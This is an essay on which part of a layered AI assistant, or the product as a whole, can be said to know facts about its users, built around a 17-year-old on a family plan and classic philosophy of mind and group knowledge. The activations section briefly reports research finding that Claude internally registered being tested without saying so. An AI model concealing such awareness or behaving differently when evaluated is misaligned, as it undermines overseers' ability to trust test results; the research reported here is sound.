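# Where a layered AI product's knowledge of its users resides, and what would count as its knowing them

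## What a layered AI product is, and two questions about what it knows

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of several programs. A language model writes the replies. Other programs keep notes on past conversations, hold the account records, score messages for signs of danger and choose the text that the language model receives. The company sells these programs under one name, and people see them and talk about them as one thing. They say that ChatGPT knows where they live, or that it has forgotten their daughter's name.

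A *layered AI product* is any assistant that people buy and use as one thing but that is made of separately built *components*, which pass information to one another. Philosophers and logicians have long asked what it takes for a person or group to know something. Machine-learning researchers can now read, and sometimes alter, part of what a language model computes about the person typing. Courts and regulators have to settle what a company knew about a user. All of them need to identify what has the knowledge, which is difficult with an assistant.

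### The components

In everyday use, "large language model" can mean either the model itself or the whole product built around it. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, urged writers to distinguish the two. Strictly, a language model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that could come next. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, describes the two loops that turn this function into a chatbot. An inner loop draws one token after another until a reply is complete, and an outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies. The language model that writes an assistant's replies is its *chat model*.

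The software around the chat model is called the *harness*. It assembles the text that the model receives, runs tools such as web search, and carries messages between components. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) represents an AI agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩, a model and a harness, and divides the harness into six jobs: observation, context, control, action, state, and verification with governance. M can stand for several models with different abilities and costs, so "the model" may not refer to a single model.

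A *memory store* is a database of notes or past conversations. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. A *classifier* is a model that scores a message or an account for one property, such as risk of self-harm. An *account service* holds the data the company needs for billing and login.

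### One message from start to finish

Suppose a user types, "Can I sign a lease on my own?" In most places the answer depends on whether the user is at least 18.

The harness first builds the *context*, the whole text that the chat model receives for one reply. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it as the set of tokens included when sampling from the model, and includes in it the system instructions, tools, outside data and message history. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes how agent programs such as Claude Code and Codex assemble it. The harness composes a hidden opening text, the system prompt, from modules: a persona, memory from earlier sessions, guidance on tools, facts about the computing environment, rules of behaviour and special skills. It then adds the conversation, calls the model, and sends the output to the user or to a tool. It adds the tool's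 result to the context and shortens the text if it has grown too long.

The product adds facts about the user at the assembly stage. OpenAI tells ChatGPT's users that it may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones. ChatGPT searches the history only when a search is likely to help, so a stored note about the user can be missing from the context of a message for which it matters.

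Classifiers run alongside the chat model. In a post on user wellbeing, Anthropic describes one as "a small AI model" that scans active conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thoughts. When it detects them, a banner with helplines appears, whatever the chat model writes. Anthropic also runs detection models whose flags can block a reply. The product can thus respond to something about a person without involving its chat model.

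The chat model then writes its answer and may also write a new note. In ChatGPT, a tool called "bio" saves these notes. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 of them from 80 users who had requested their records under European law and donated them. A search for phrases such as "remember" or "note that" found no request by the user to store anything in 96% of cases. The researchers judged that 84% of the notes rested directly on what the user had said.

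A chat model keeps nothing after it replies. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, calls the model stateless, meaning that it retains only what the caller puts back into the next prompt. When a chatbot "remembers" what someone wrote ten minutes ago, some program has put the transcript back into the model's prompt. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* instructs developers who use Claude through its programming interface to send the full conversation with every request, and adds that the earlier "replies" in it need not have come from Claude. A newer option, still in testing, lets the service hold the conversation for them, though a thread expires five minutes after its last request. The model still has to process the transcript as text.

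### Weights, stored records and activations

Information about a user can sit in three quite different places.

The *weights* are the numbers that training fixes inside a language model. They are the same for every conversation and every user, and they can contain facts about particular people. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from training data and gave models the words that had preceded each one. Pythia-6.9b, an older open model, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest model in the same family reproduced 2.7%. Models also learn associations between a person and an attribute. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tested such associations for 200 individuals on 15 models and found that memorisation rises with model size and with how much the web contains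 about the person. The weights are therefore unlikely to contain facts about a typical school pupil. A later model's weights could, because OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts unless the user switches this off.

The second place a product holds knowledge of its users is in records outside the model, such as the memory store and the account database. A product may keep more of these records than its users suspect. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, separate from ordinary memory, and turning memory off does not turn off this use of context. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's own evaluations, so some of what they record about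 people is presumably wrong.

The third place is the computation. While a model processes a text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, which depend on the weights and the context. Whatever these numbers represent about the person in the conversation, right or wrong, is the *user model*. It may include things that the harness never supplied as text and that the reply never mentions. Research on a different subject shows that activations can represent something that is missing from the model's output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that translates activations into sentences. On 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, the translations indicated that Claude believed it was being tested. In a separate test of destructive behaviour the figure was 16%, though Claude never said it suspected a test. The translations are fallible,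 and some describe details that were not in the text.

Even a simple inference about a user draws on all three. If a stored note records that a user is in the final year of school, the harness has to copy the note into the context. The weights supply the general knowledge that pupils in their final year are usually 17 or 18. The model combines the two facts only in its activations, and has to do so again for the next reply.

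### The 17-year-old on the family plan

In this example, the user who asks about the lease is 17. The product is invented, but its memory store and age classifier have real counterparts.

The memory store holds a note that the user is in the final year of school, and so is 17 or 18. The account service lists two children on a family plan, aged 17 and 19, but does not show which one is the user. An age classifier has given the account a score of 0.7 for "under 18". The harness copies only the memory note into the context.

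| Component | What it has | Ages it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Memory store | "In the final school year" | 17 or 18 |
| Account service | One of two children, aged 17 and 19 | 17 or 19 |
| Age classifier | 0.7 for "under 18" | All |
| Chat model | The memory note, as text in its context | 17 or 18 |

Does the product know that the user is a minor?

According to the first record, the note, the user is 17 or 18. According to the second, the family plan, the user is 17 or 19. Together they show that the user must be 17. A short program that matched the records by account number could work this out, but nobody has written one. Logicians call such a fact distributed knowledge, meaning that it follows from the parts' combined information but not from any one part's. The chat model has only the note, so the most it can do is explain that the answer about the lease depends on whether the user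 has turned 18.

The score is a different kind of evidence. If the classifier is well calibrated, about seven in ten accounts with a score of 0.7 belong to minors. The score rules out neither a minor nor an adult, and the 19-year-old sibling could have received the same score by using the product in the same way. Yet it may be the only item in the table with any practical effect. If the company restricts accounts that score above 0.6, this user gets the version for teenagers, whereas a cut-off of 0.8 would leave the account unchanged.

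Real age classifiers also rely on indirect evidence. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's, it said the system considers how long an account has existed, what time of day the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds general topics of conversation. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up, and it can change later. OpenAI says the system makes mistakes, and adults it misjudges can have their age checked by an outside company, Persona, using a selfie or an identity document.

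### Which thing knows, and what counts as knowing

Two people who disagree about the example may be disagreeing about either of two questions.

One question is which thing is the *knower*, the thing that has the knowledge. It could be the chat model, another component, or a single conversation, which has its own transcript and context. It could also be the product as a whole, or the company, whose staff may never have looked at any of the records. "The chat model does not know" and "the company knows" can both be true, and people who argue only about what "ChatGPT" knows will tend to miss this.

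The other question is what relation to a fact counts as knowing it. It might be enough for the product to hold a record from which the fact follows. Or perhaps some part of the product must have drawn the conclusion, or must be able to give it when asked, or must act on it. A score of 0.7 also raises the question of how much confidence knowing requires. Shanahan grants that a language model "stores" knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does, but holds that anyone who says Wikipedia *knew* something is speaking figuratively. The same doubt applies to a memory store that contains a correct note.

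Settling one question does not settle the other. If everyone agrees to ask only about the chat model, they can still disagree over whether it knows that it is dealing with a pupil. Its context contains a note about the final school year, but the note may be a year old, or the sibling may have borrowed the account. People who agree that knowing requires some part of the product to have drawn a conclusion can still disagree over whether a conclusion drawn in the classifier belongs to the product.

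Knowing facts about a particular user is also different from having the concept of a user, the idea that there is someone who asks, reads the answer and has an age. An account database can store a user's age as 17 without having that concept. A chat model starting a new conversation might conceivably have the concept without any facts about the individual. Shanahan links the two. He argued in 2022 that a simple question-answering system, by which he meant a bare chatbot with no memory store or tools, does not know that a person is asking, and by implication "knows nothing about that person". By 2024 he found it natural to say, loosely, that ChatGPT knows someone is a computer scientist, and he held that talk of belief needs fewer caveats as systems gain senses and ways of acting.

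### Why the answers matter

Where a fact about a person is stored determines what they can do about it. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the saved memory that came from it, and OpenAI advises users who want something gone to remove both, along with any file or connected app that contains it. Removing a fact from a model's weights is harder. A search engine can drop an entry from its index, but as Staufer explains, a language model spreads what it has learned across its parameters, with no link back to the source. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a study of how further training can revive private information, cites evidence that facts can remain recoverable even after a model has largely stopped producing them. Regulators disagree about whether weights contain personal data. The Hamburg and Danish authorities have argued that they do not, while the European Data Protection Board holds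 that models trained on such data cannot always count as anonymous.

Safety measures often depend on a judgement about who the user is. OpenAI applies ChatGPT for Teens to every under-18 user it can detect (Constantin 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*), and that version leaves out romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings. Claude.ai allows only adults. If a user mentions being under 18, Anthropic's classifiers flag the conversation for review, and the company disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. In the example, whether the company has failed a 17-year-old may depend on whether two records that nobody joined count as knowledge.

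A chatbot's description of what it knows about a user can be incomplete or partly made up. Users can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them, but OpenAI warns that the memory summary on the settings page is incomplete and that the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that shaped it. A chat model can also supply details that no record contains. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tests for this by giving a model three facts about a user and a task to do for that person. The model must then label each personal claim in its own answer as stated in the facts, reasonably inferred, based on a stereotype or made up. Even a model that labeled every claim correctly could account only for what was in its context. If the user with the lease asked whether the assistant knew their age, the chat model could truthfully answer that it had them down as 17 or 18, but that answer would leave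 out the family plan, which is stored in another database.

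## Arguments about whether a part or the whole is the knower

The chat model in the lease example never receives the family-plan record, so it cannot know what follows from that record and the school note together. It is less clear whether the product as a whole can know it. Philosophers argued about similar cases long before chatbots: a man who follows rules in a room, a cockpit crew among its instruments, a man who relies on a notebook, and a scientific community with a forgotten article in its library. In each case, people disagree about whether a part, the whole, or nothing at all can be said to know or understand.

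### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English instruction book. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. Searle, who reads no Chinese, looks up their shapes in the book, copies out the symbols it prescribes and pushes them back. His answers are so good that the people outside think a Chinese speaker is inside. Searle was arguing against "strong AI", the view that the right program is enough to make a computer understand language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out his reasoning in three steps. If strong AI is true, there is a program that would make anything running it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore, strong AI is false.

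Defenders of the *systems reply* grant that the man does not understand Chinese, but argue that the whole system may. He is only one part of it, they say, like a computer's processor. The system also includes the instructions, the database and the sheets on which he writes intermediate results. Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions and the database, do every calculation in his head and walk out of the room. He would then be the entire system, he argued, and still would not know the Chinese word for "hamburger".

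The original Chinese room argument infers that the whole room doesn't understand Chinese because the man, who is only part of it, doesn't. Jack Copeland objected in 2002 that this inference is invalid. He found the mistake even plainer in a variant where a crowd of people carries out the program together, since the crowd might understand Chinese even if no individual in it does. The reply that the man could memorise the whole program avoids this objection by making him the whole system, but it assumes that a person understands whatever any process inside him understands. Copeland doubted this too, arguing that modules in our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though few cricketers could solve one on paper.

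The systems reply is also incomplete, because even if the inference from part to whole fails, the whole may still understand nothing. Some defenders appeal to behaviour. Ray Kurzweil, for instance, holds that a system that appears able to understand Chinese must understand it, which is close to what Searle denied. Shaffer argues in a 2009 paper, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the familiar versions of the reply beg the question.

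The *virtual mind* reply, which matters more for assistants, holds that a running system may create an agent distinct from both the man and the system as a whole. David Cole pointed out that if the questions included "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers would not be Searle's. He then imagined one program that answers in Chinese and in Korean, with different memories and opinions in each language. Each answerer denies speaking the other's language. A single mind could not have both sets of traits, so Cole concluded that neither mind is identical with the thing that runs the program. An assistant that serves many people at once resembles this case, because it can treat its user as a vegetarian in one conversation and suggest a steakhouse in another.

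Searle's argument is about understanding meaning, and a fluent Chinese speaker might still not know how old the questioner is. If Searle is right, combining the records about the 17-year-old would not help, because the product understands none of them. If he is wrong, one still has to decide which records belong to the thing that understands.

### The charge of a part-whole fallacy

Margaret Boden accused Searle of a category mistake. In her view, the brain causes a person's intelligence but does not have it, and Searle had treated an inner part as the one that should understand. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, Max Bennett and Peter Hacker (2003) made a similar charge against neuroscientists who write that the brain believes, decides or knows. They call this the *mereological fallacy*, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. They argue that we learn to apply "knows"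 to people based on what people say and do. A brain does not say or do anything in the way a person does, so they conclude that the sentence "the brain knows" lacks a clear meaning rather than being false.

Bennett and Hacker follow Wittgenstein, who reserved words such as "knows" and "believes" for living human beings and whatever behaves like them. By this standard, it makes no sense to say that the age classifier believes the user is a minor. The standard does not favour the product either, because an assistant behaves like a person only in conversation. Everyone agrees that a brain is part of a person or an animal, but with a layered product, anyone who objects that "knows" applies only to the whole must first say whether the whole is the conversation, the product or the company.

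In *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2007), a book of exchanges with Bennett and Hacker, Daniel Dennett agreed that it would be a mistake to credit parts of a brain with full-blown beliefs. He argued that scientists credit them with something weaker, and need to do so to explain how a whole person can arise from parts that are each less capable than a person. Such talk is justified where it explains and predicts. Dennett's reply suits software well, since engineers give each component a separate job and can state its inputs. It also limits what anyone should claim for the classifier. Saying that the classifier "takes this account to be a minor's" lets us predict that the account will lose some features, but not that the classifier could give a reason or work out that a 17-year-old usually cannot sign a lease.

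### A bare language model and the system around it

Shanahan bases his warning about the word "knows" on a comparison between a person and a simple chatbot. Alice asks her husband Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, then asks the chatbot, and both answer "Burundi". Bob understands that Alice wants to know, and if she doubts him he can look at a map or argue the point. The language model inside the chatbot supplies likely continuations of a text. Shanahan concedes that the model might "know" which words tend to follow which, but he distinguishes this from knowing the fact. Someone can know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle twinkle", for example, even though the resulting phrase doesn't state a fact. Shanahan thinks it is not a category error to ask whether the whole chatbot has beliefs, but he concludes that a simple one does not.

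Part of this reasoning is open to the objection that it commits what Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the *redescription fallacy*. The fallacy is to infer that because training rewarded a model for predicting the next token, the model does nothing else and so cannot have more sophisticated abilities. They object that developers also train chat models for purposes other than prediction, and that the goal that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. A model that learned to predict text may also have learned to track who is asking, and only a study of the trained model can show whether it did.

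Shanahan has since rejected the reading that this objection attacks. In his 2024 clarification, he regrets writing sentences that sound reductionist and explains that he is asking when a word is appropriate, not offering a theory of what models ultimately are. He still thinks it is misleading to say that something completely passive has beliefs. His example is a pot that may or may not be full of water. A person can walk over, look, and act differently because of what they found, and Shanahan thinks the word "belief" was originally used in situations like this. A simple chatbot cannot do that. One that can process images, retrieve web pages or run code comes closer, and one with a body comes closer still.

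By this test, it might be more accurate to describe an assistant as knowing something than to say the same of its chat model. The chat model in the lease example can find out the user's age only by asking. With a product like ChatGPT, OpenAI can also rely on an outside age check and change the account accordingly, much as a person can go over to look at the pot. But the result may not reach the chat model, which could go on describing the user as 17 or 18 after another part of the product had established the user's age.

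### Cockpits and notebooks

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Edwin Hutchins studied how an airliner's crew prepares to land. As the plane slows, the crew extends flaps and slats on the wings, and each setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the plane's weight. The pilots look up the speeds for that day's weight on a printed card. They prop the card where both can see it and move small markers, known as speed bugs, to those speeds on the airspeed dial. During the approach, they watch the needle's position relative to the next marker, so neither pilot has to recall a number.

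Hutchins studied the cockpit as a whole and traced each speed from card to dial to spoken call-out. In his account, the markers on the dial remind the pilot and are also part of the process by which the cockpit remembers. A fact can be traced through an assistant in the same way. The note about the final school year passes from the memory store through the harness into the context, where it shapes the reply. The family plan's list of birth dates goes only to the billing system and does not reach the context.

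The comparison is weakened by the fact that a cockpit contains two people who know what a speed is and why the markers matter, while an assistant contains no such people. A sceptic can say that the pilots know the speeds and that "the cockpit remembers" is a manner of speaking. Hutchins gives good grounds for thinking that nobody can explain the landing only by what is in the pilots' heads, but it takes a further argument to show that the cockpit knows the speeds in the ordinary sense.

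Andy Clark and David Chalmers tried to supply such an argument in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook, hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it, because the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. They list four features of the notebook that support this, but are unsure whether the last is necessary.

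| Condition | Otto's notebook | A memory store like ChatGPT's |
|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | Otto always carries it and seldom acts without it | Partly met: the product searches past chats only when a search seems likely to help |
| Easy access | He finds the entry without difficulty | Met for a note in the context, failed for one that the harness leaves out |
| Automatic endorsement | He trusts what he reads | Uncertain: the chat model may rely on a note or question it |
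| Past endorsement | He accepted the fact, and wrote it down for that reason | Depends on who counts as Otto |

The bottom row shows the main problem, which is deciding who or what corresponds to Otto. In ChatGPT, the chat model writes the saved notes, usually without the user asking. If Otto is the product, earlier conversations are part of his own past and he wrote the notes himself, but if he is only the present conversation, someone else wrote them. Clark and Chalmers started with a man whose other beliefs nobody doubts and asked how far his mind extends, but people disagree about whether an assistant has any counterpart to Otto. The best candidate may even be the user, who might rely on the memory store for a shopping list or the name of a medicine.

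The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Otto's case with Searle's memorising answer. If Otto can regain an ability by moving his memory into a notebook, then Searle should gain whatever abilities the room had by moving its contents into his head. Searle holds that he would still not understand Chinese, and infers that the room didn't either. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object to Otto's case for a different reason, arguing that a thing does not become part of someone's thinking just because it regularly feeds into it. Applied to an assistant, their view implies that the memory store would be a source the chat model uses, like a web page.

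### The conversation as the knower

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people who use a chatbot are talking to a "quasi-agent", a virtual entity that belongs to the thread of a conversation. The prefix lets him postpone the question of whether this entity has a mind. Interpretivists hold that believing something is simply behaving in a way that others can interpret as believing it. Most philosophers reject this as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it to define *quasi-belief*. In a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a system has a quasi-belief whenever a suitable scheme of interpretation, applied to what it does, would attribute the corresponding belief to it. Chalmers admits that this standard is easy to meet, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the apartment.

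Chalmers arrives at the thread by eliminating other candidates. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that he wants a single system that really processes the messages and writes the replies, lasts through the conversation, has reasonably coherent apparent beliefs, and has the beliefs it appears to have. He rejects the model itself because it is an abstract function that does not change as a conversation goes on and behaves quite differently in different conversations. He also rejects any particular machine, since one reply may come from New York and the next from Texas, and each machine serves many conversations at once. He then considers a *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, on whatever hardware. But a product may switch models halfway through a conversation. A *thread* survives the switch because it is a series of instances, each of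 which receives the conversation so far from the one before.

By this definition, a thread can quasi-believe what the user has told it and what the harness has inserted, but a fact that stays in the account database is outside the thread. A new chat that receives a one-line note from an old one does not continue the old thread, because it has not received the old conversation itself. If a user mentions a bereavement in March and a new chat brings it up in April from such a note, the two chats are different threads, even though the product's name and manner are the same.

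Congdon doubts that threads are this stable. He suggests that a product could alternate between two models token by token and the reply would probably still make sense, though he has not tried it. If so, nothing larger than the production of a single token has a special claim to be the knower. He also notes that an instruction to play a villain can immediately reverse a chatbot's apparent beliefs, and questions how useful it is to attribute beliefs that change so easily. Knowledge of facts about a user might be more stable than values, since a chatbot playing a villain can still remember the user's age. But Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that even how a model internally marks claims as true or false varies with the character it is playing.

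Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread because a different model that takes over a conversation cannot use the vectors the first model stored. This bears directly on what a model has inferred about its user. A language model computes and stores these vectors as it processes each token, and later steps can retrieve them. In Llama 3 70B, an open model, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 earlier positions), and each link carries 128 numbers. Some of what the links carry resembles a plan. When researchers had Claude complete a rhyming couplet, a representation of the final word, "rabbit", was active before the model had begun the line. A different model would have to process the transcript again from the start and might end the line with "habit" instead.

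The same would hold for a judgement about age. Suppose the first model has inferred from homework questions and spelling that the user is probably at school, but its replies don't mention this. After a switch, the homework questions remain in the transcript, but the inference is lost unless the second model makes it again. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession, if it contains any. They see no comparable break when the product moves a conversation to another server but keeps the same model, because recomputing the vectors brings back almost exactly the same states.

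In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto*, Jonathan Birch (2025) argues that only the text carries over from one exchange in a conversation to the next. Ten exchanges might pass through ten data centres. He compares this to a patient seeing a different doctor at each appointment, since the doctors do not become one person by sharing detailed notes. Birch allows that a model might have momentary mental states, but he regards the companion who seems to be there throughout as an illusion.

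Beckmann and Butlin answer that the stored vectors connect one step with the next far more richly than a transcript does. That is true while the vectors last. But they also say that services usually rebuild the vectors when a conversation changes servers, so at those points only the transcript and the fixed weights connect the steps. The doctor comparison also counts less against knowledge of the user than against friendship with the user. A doctor who has just read a patient's notes knows about the patient's allergy, even if they have never met. Birch may be right that no persisting companion remembers the user, but a model that reads "final school year" in its context might still have whatever a knower needs for the length of one reply.

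Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, disagree with Birch about where the mind is. They point out that two runs of one model are duplicates in a way that two doctors are not, but concede that this does not help when a product switches between different models. Their main proposal is that the mind belongs to a *character* that emerges between user and model as each tries to anticipate the other. On this view, several models can sustain one character because it is not inside any of them.

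Keeling and Street test the idea against a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which one player plays a ruthless queen and another a bard. We can predict much of the game by attributing beliefs and desires to the queen and the bard. But we can predict it more simply and reliably by attributing them only to the players, so the queen and the bard do not count as having minds. Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character is different, because nobody can predict the conversation efficiently without attributing mental states to the character. They compare it to a "glider" in the Game of Life, a moving shape that is real although it consists only of cells switching on and off. They assume, but do not defend, that useful prediction is enough for having a mind, and they take no position on consciousness.

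If they are right, the user is part of what knows the user, and "what the product knows" refers to something partly outside the product. Critics could also object to the comparison with the game. The queen fails the test because there is a better explanation at the level of the players. Researchers who can predict a chatbot's replies from the model's activations might one day offer that kind of explanation for the character.

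A familiar character is poor evidence that the assistant remembers anyone. In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) asks what people recognise when they find a reply typical of Claude. He suggests that it may be a real pattern of dispositions, though no controlled tests have confirmed this yet. The pattern can appear at the start of a new conversation that inherits nothing from earlier ones, and it can disappear during a single long conversation. Users who recognise Claude's manner may therefore be wrong to expect it to know their name, even if they are right that the manner is the same. Loi also reports that Douglas and colleagues (2026) found six coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI. One of them includes the model together with the software and situation around it, which is close to the layered product.

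### Groups that know more than their members

The nearest human comparison to the whole product or company is a group. Margaret Gilbert, in *On Social Facts* (1989) and related papers, argues that a group can believe something that its members do not. In her example, members of a poetry discussion circle settle on a reading of a poem and let it stand as the group's view, although some or even all of them privately disagree. It is the group's belief because they are jointly committed to upholding it as a body, and a member who contradicts it without warning gives the others grounds for complaint. A memory store and a classifier cannot make commitments or complain, so Gilbert's account applies to the company's staff. The staff might jointly adopt the rule that accounts scoring above 0.6 belong to minors, but that is a policy on scores, adopted by people who have never heard of this user.

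Alexander Bird goes further in *Social Knowing* (2010). He describes a scientist who publishes a sound discovery in an obscure journal. The few people who read it later forget it or die, and years afterwards another researcher finds the article. Bird holds that the discovery remained part of scientific knowledge even while no living person knew it. In his view, a community knows things through structures, such as journals and libraries, that work roughly as perception and memory do in a person. Such a structure must produce statements, have some way to filter out false ones, and inform what the community does or investigates next.

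Bird's conditions fit databases better than Gilbert's do. A stored note is a statement, and the harness feeds it into replies. Databases meet the filter condition least well. Most of ChatGPT's saved notes rest directly on the user's words, but that doesn't mean the notes have been checked, and a peer-reviewed journal does more checking. Bird's account also requires the system to have produced the statement. In the example, nobody has written "this user is 17". The two records about the user contain only the premises for that conclusion, whereas the forgotten article contains the discovery itself.

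Jennifer Lackey (2021), in *The Epistemology of Groups*, denies that a group can know something none of its members knows. Someone who knows something can normally act on it and reason from it, and a group whose members have all forgotten a discovery can do neither. In her account, a group's beliefs must rest on the beliefs of its *operative members*, those with the authority to decide for it. A defender of Bird can answer that we still say people knew things they had forgotten for years, provided the right prompt would bring them back. That answer is plausible for a library with an index or a memory store with a working search, but it fails for two databases that no program searches together, because no prompt would produce the conclusion that follows from combining them. Courts face a version of this dispute when the facts about a customer are scattered among a company's employees.

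Computers complicate Lackey's link between knowledge and action. She could assume that a group acts through people, but a product can automatically restrict an account based on a number that no employee has seen. A program that acts reliably on a stored fact weakens the case for requiring knowing members if the group needs them in order to act, but not if it needs them so that someone takes responsibility for the action.

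### The 17-year-old again

The example has three versions. In the original, the two records stay apart, and the harness gives the chat model only the school note. In the second, the company writes the missing program, which matches the records, stores "17" on the account and switches on the restrictions for teenagers, but gives the chat model none of this information. In the third, the harness also copies "17" into the context. The table gives each view's most natural answer to whether anything in the system knows that the user is 17.

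| View | Records stay apart | Program stores "17" and restricts the account | Chat model also receives "17" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | No | No | No |
| Systems reply | No | Possibly, the product | Possibly, the product |
| Hutchins | No | Yes, the product | Yes, the product |
| Chalmers | No | No | The thread quasi-believes it |
| Bird | No | Yes, if the matching is reliable | Yes, if the matching is reliable |
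| Lackey | No | Only if responsible staff learn of it | Only if responsible staff learn of it |

While the records stay apart, every view implies that neither a part nor the whole product knows the user is 17. The thread quasi-believes that the user is 17 or 18, and so does the character that Keeling and Street describe. The product remembers the school year in the sense that a cockpit remembers its speeds. That the user is 17 is still only distributed knowledge, which means it follows from the records combined. Anyone who claims the product knew all along has to argue that holding the premises is enough, and even Bird, the least demanding of these philosophers, requires more.

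The classifier's score does not change this. Dennett could say that the classifier believes, in a thin sense, that the user is a minor, but it might also classify the 19-year-old sibling as a minor, so it falls well short of knowing this user's age.

The views differ once the program has stored "17" as the user's age. The product acts on that fact every time the user opens the app, and if we treat the product as Otto, the stored number meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions about as well as his notebook does. But the chat model would still tell the user that the lease depends on whether they have turned 18. For Hutchins and Bird, the product knows the user's age and one of its parts has not been informed. For Chalmers, the thing the user is talking to does not know it, whatever the rest of the company's software does. Birch would add that nothing in the conversation lasts long enough to be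 kept uninformed.

Once "17" is in the context, most of the remaining disagreement is about words such as "belief" and "understanding". Searle, Bennett and Hacker would still deny that the assistant knows the user's age. Shanahan might let people say that it does, as he does with the computer scientist, while reminding them how little such a system can do to check. All four would agree that an employee who opened the account, read both records and worked out the answer knows the user is 17. Gilbert and Lackey would still ask what position the employee holds before saying that the company knows it too.

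## Philosophical criteria for knowledge and belief

Philosophers distinguish storing a fact from believing it, and believing it from knowing it. The employee who worked out that the user is 17 both believes and knows it. The billing database has held one of the two records for months, but hardly anyone would say that it believes anything. In a layered product, one component may store a fact while another does whatever comes closest to believing it.

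### Storing, believing and knowing

A thing stores a fact if someone or something could recover the fact from it. An unopened letter stores its news even if the person carrying it believes the opposite. Some philosophers explain storage in terms of information, the kind smoke carries about fire and a thermometer carries about temperature. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a strict and a loose version of this idea. For Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that *p* only if *p* is certain given that state and suitable background conditions. Others require only that the state make *p* more probable. The classifier's score of 0.7 for "under 18" fails Dretske's condition but meets the looser one if minors make up less than 70% of users.

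To believe something is to take it to be true. Someone who believes it is raining will reason from that, pick up an umbrella, and reconsider if they see a dry street. Grace Helton holds that a state is a belief only if its owner ought to revise it when strong evidence counts against it, and that nobody ought to do what they cannot do. On her view, then, the owner must be able to revise it. The note about the final school year is not a belief by this standard, because it stays the same whatever the user types until some program rewrites it.

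A chat model's weights do not change during a conversation either, so Helton's argument might seem to rule out beliefs in language models altogether. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that what the model's activations represent can change in response to the user, and they think this is enough for a belief that lasts as long as the conversation.

Knowledge requires more than belief. If the employee misread the family plan and concluded that the user was 19, the employee would believe it without knowing it, because it is false. Most philosophers also exclude true beliefs that are only lucky guesses, but they disagree about how.

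### Justified true belief and its rivals

According to the classical analysis, a person S knows a proposition *p* if and only if *p* is true, S believes *p*, and S has adequate justification for believing it. Someone who correctly guesses a stranger's age does not know it, because they have no justification for the belief.

In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that these conditions are not enough for knowledge. In one example of the problem, John sees a dog in a field, mistakes it for a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but he cannot see it. His belief is true and he has good evidence for it, yet he is right only by luck. An assistant could be right about a user by the same kind of luck. Suppose the 19-year-old sibling in the lease example often borrows the account, and the classifier's score rests mainly on that sibling's childish jokes. The account does belong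 to a minor, but the classifier's evidence for this would come mostly from an adult.

*Reliabilists* hold that a belief can be knowledge if a dependable process produced it, even when its owner can give no reasons for it. This makes it easier to credit animals and machines with knowledge. The difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem, is deciding which process to measure. An age classifier might be right about 95% of all accounts but only 70% of those it scores at 0.7, and both figures describe the same program.

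Robert Nozick proposed that a belief must track the truth, which means roughly that S would not have believed *p* if *p* had been false. The imagined program that matches the school note with the family plan meets this condition. If the older sibling had been the user, there would have been no note about the final school year, and the program would not have stored "17".

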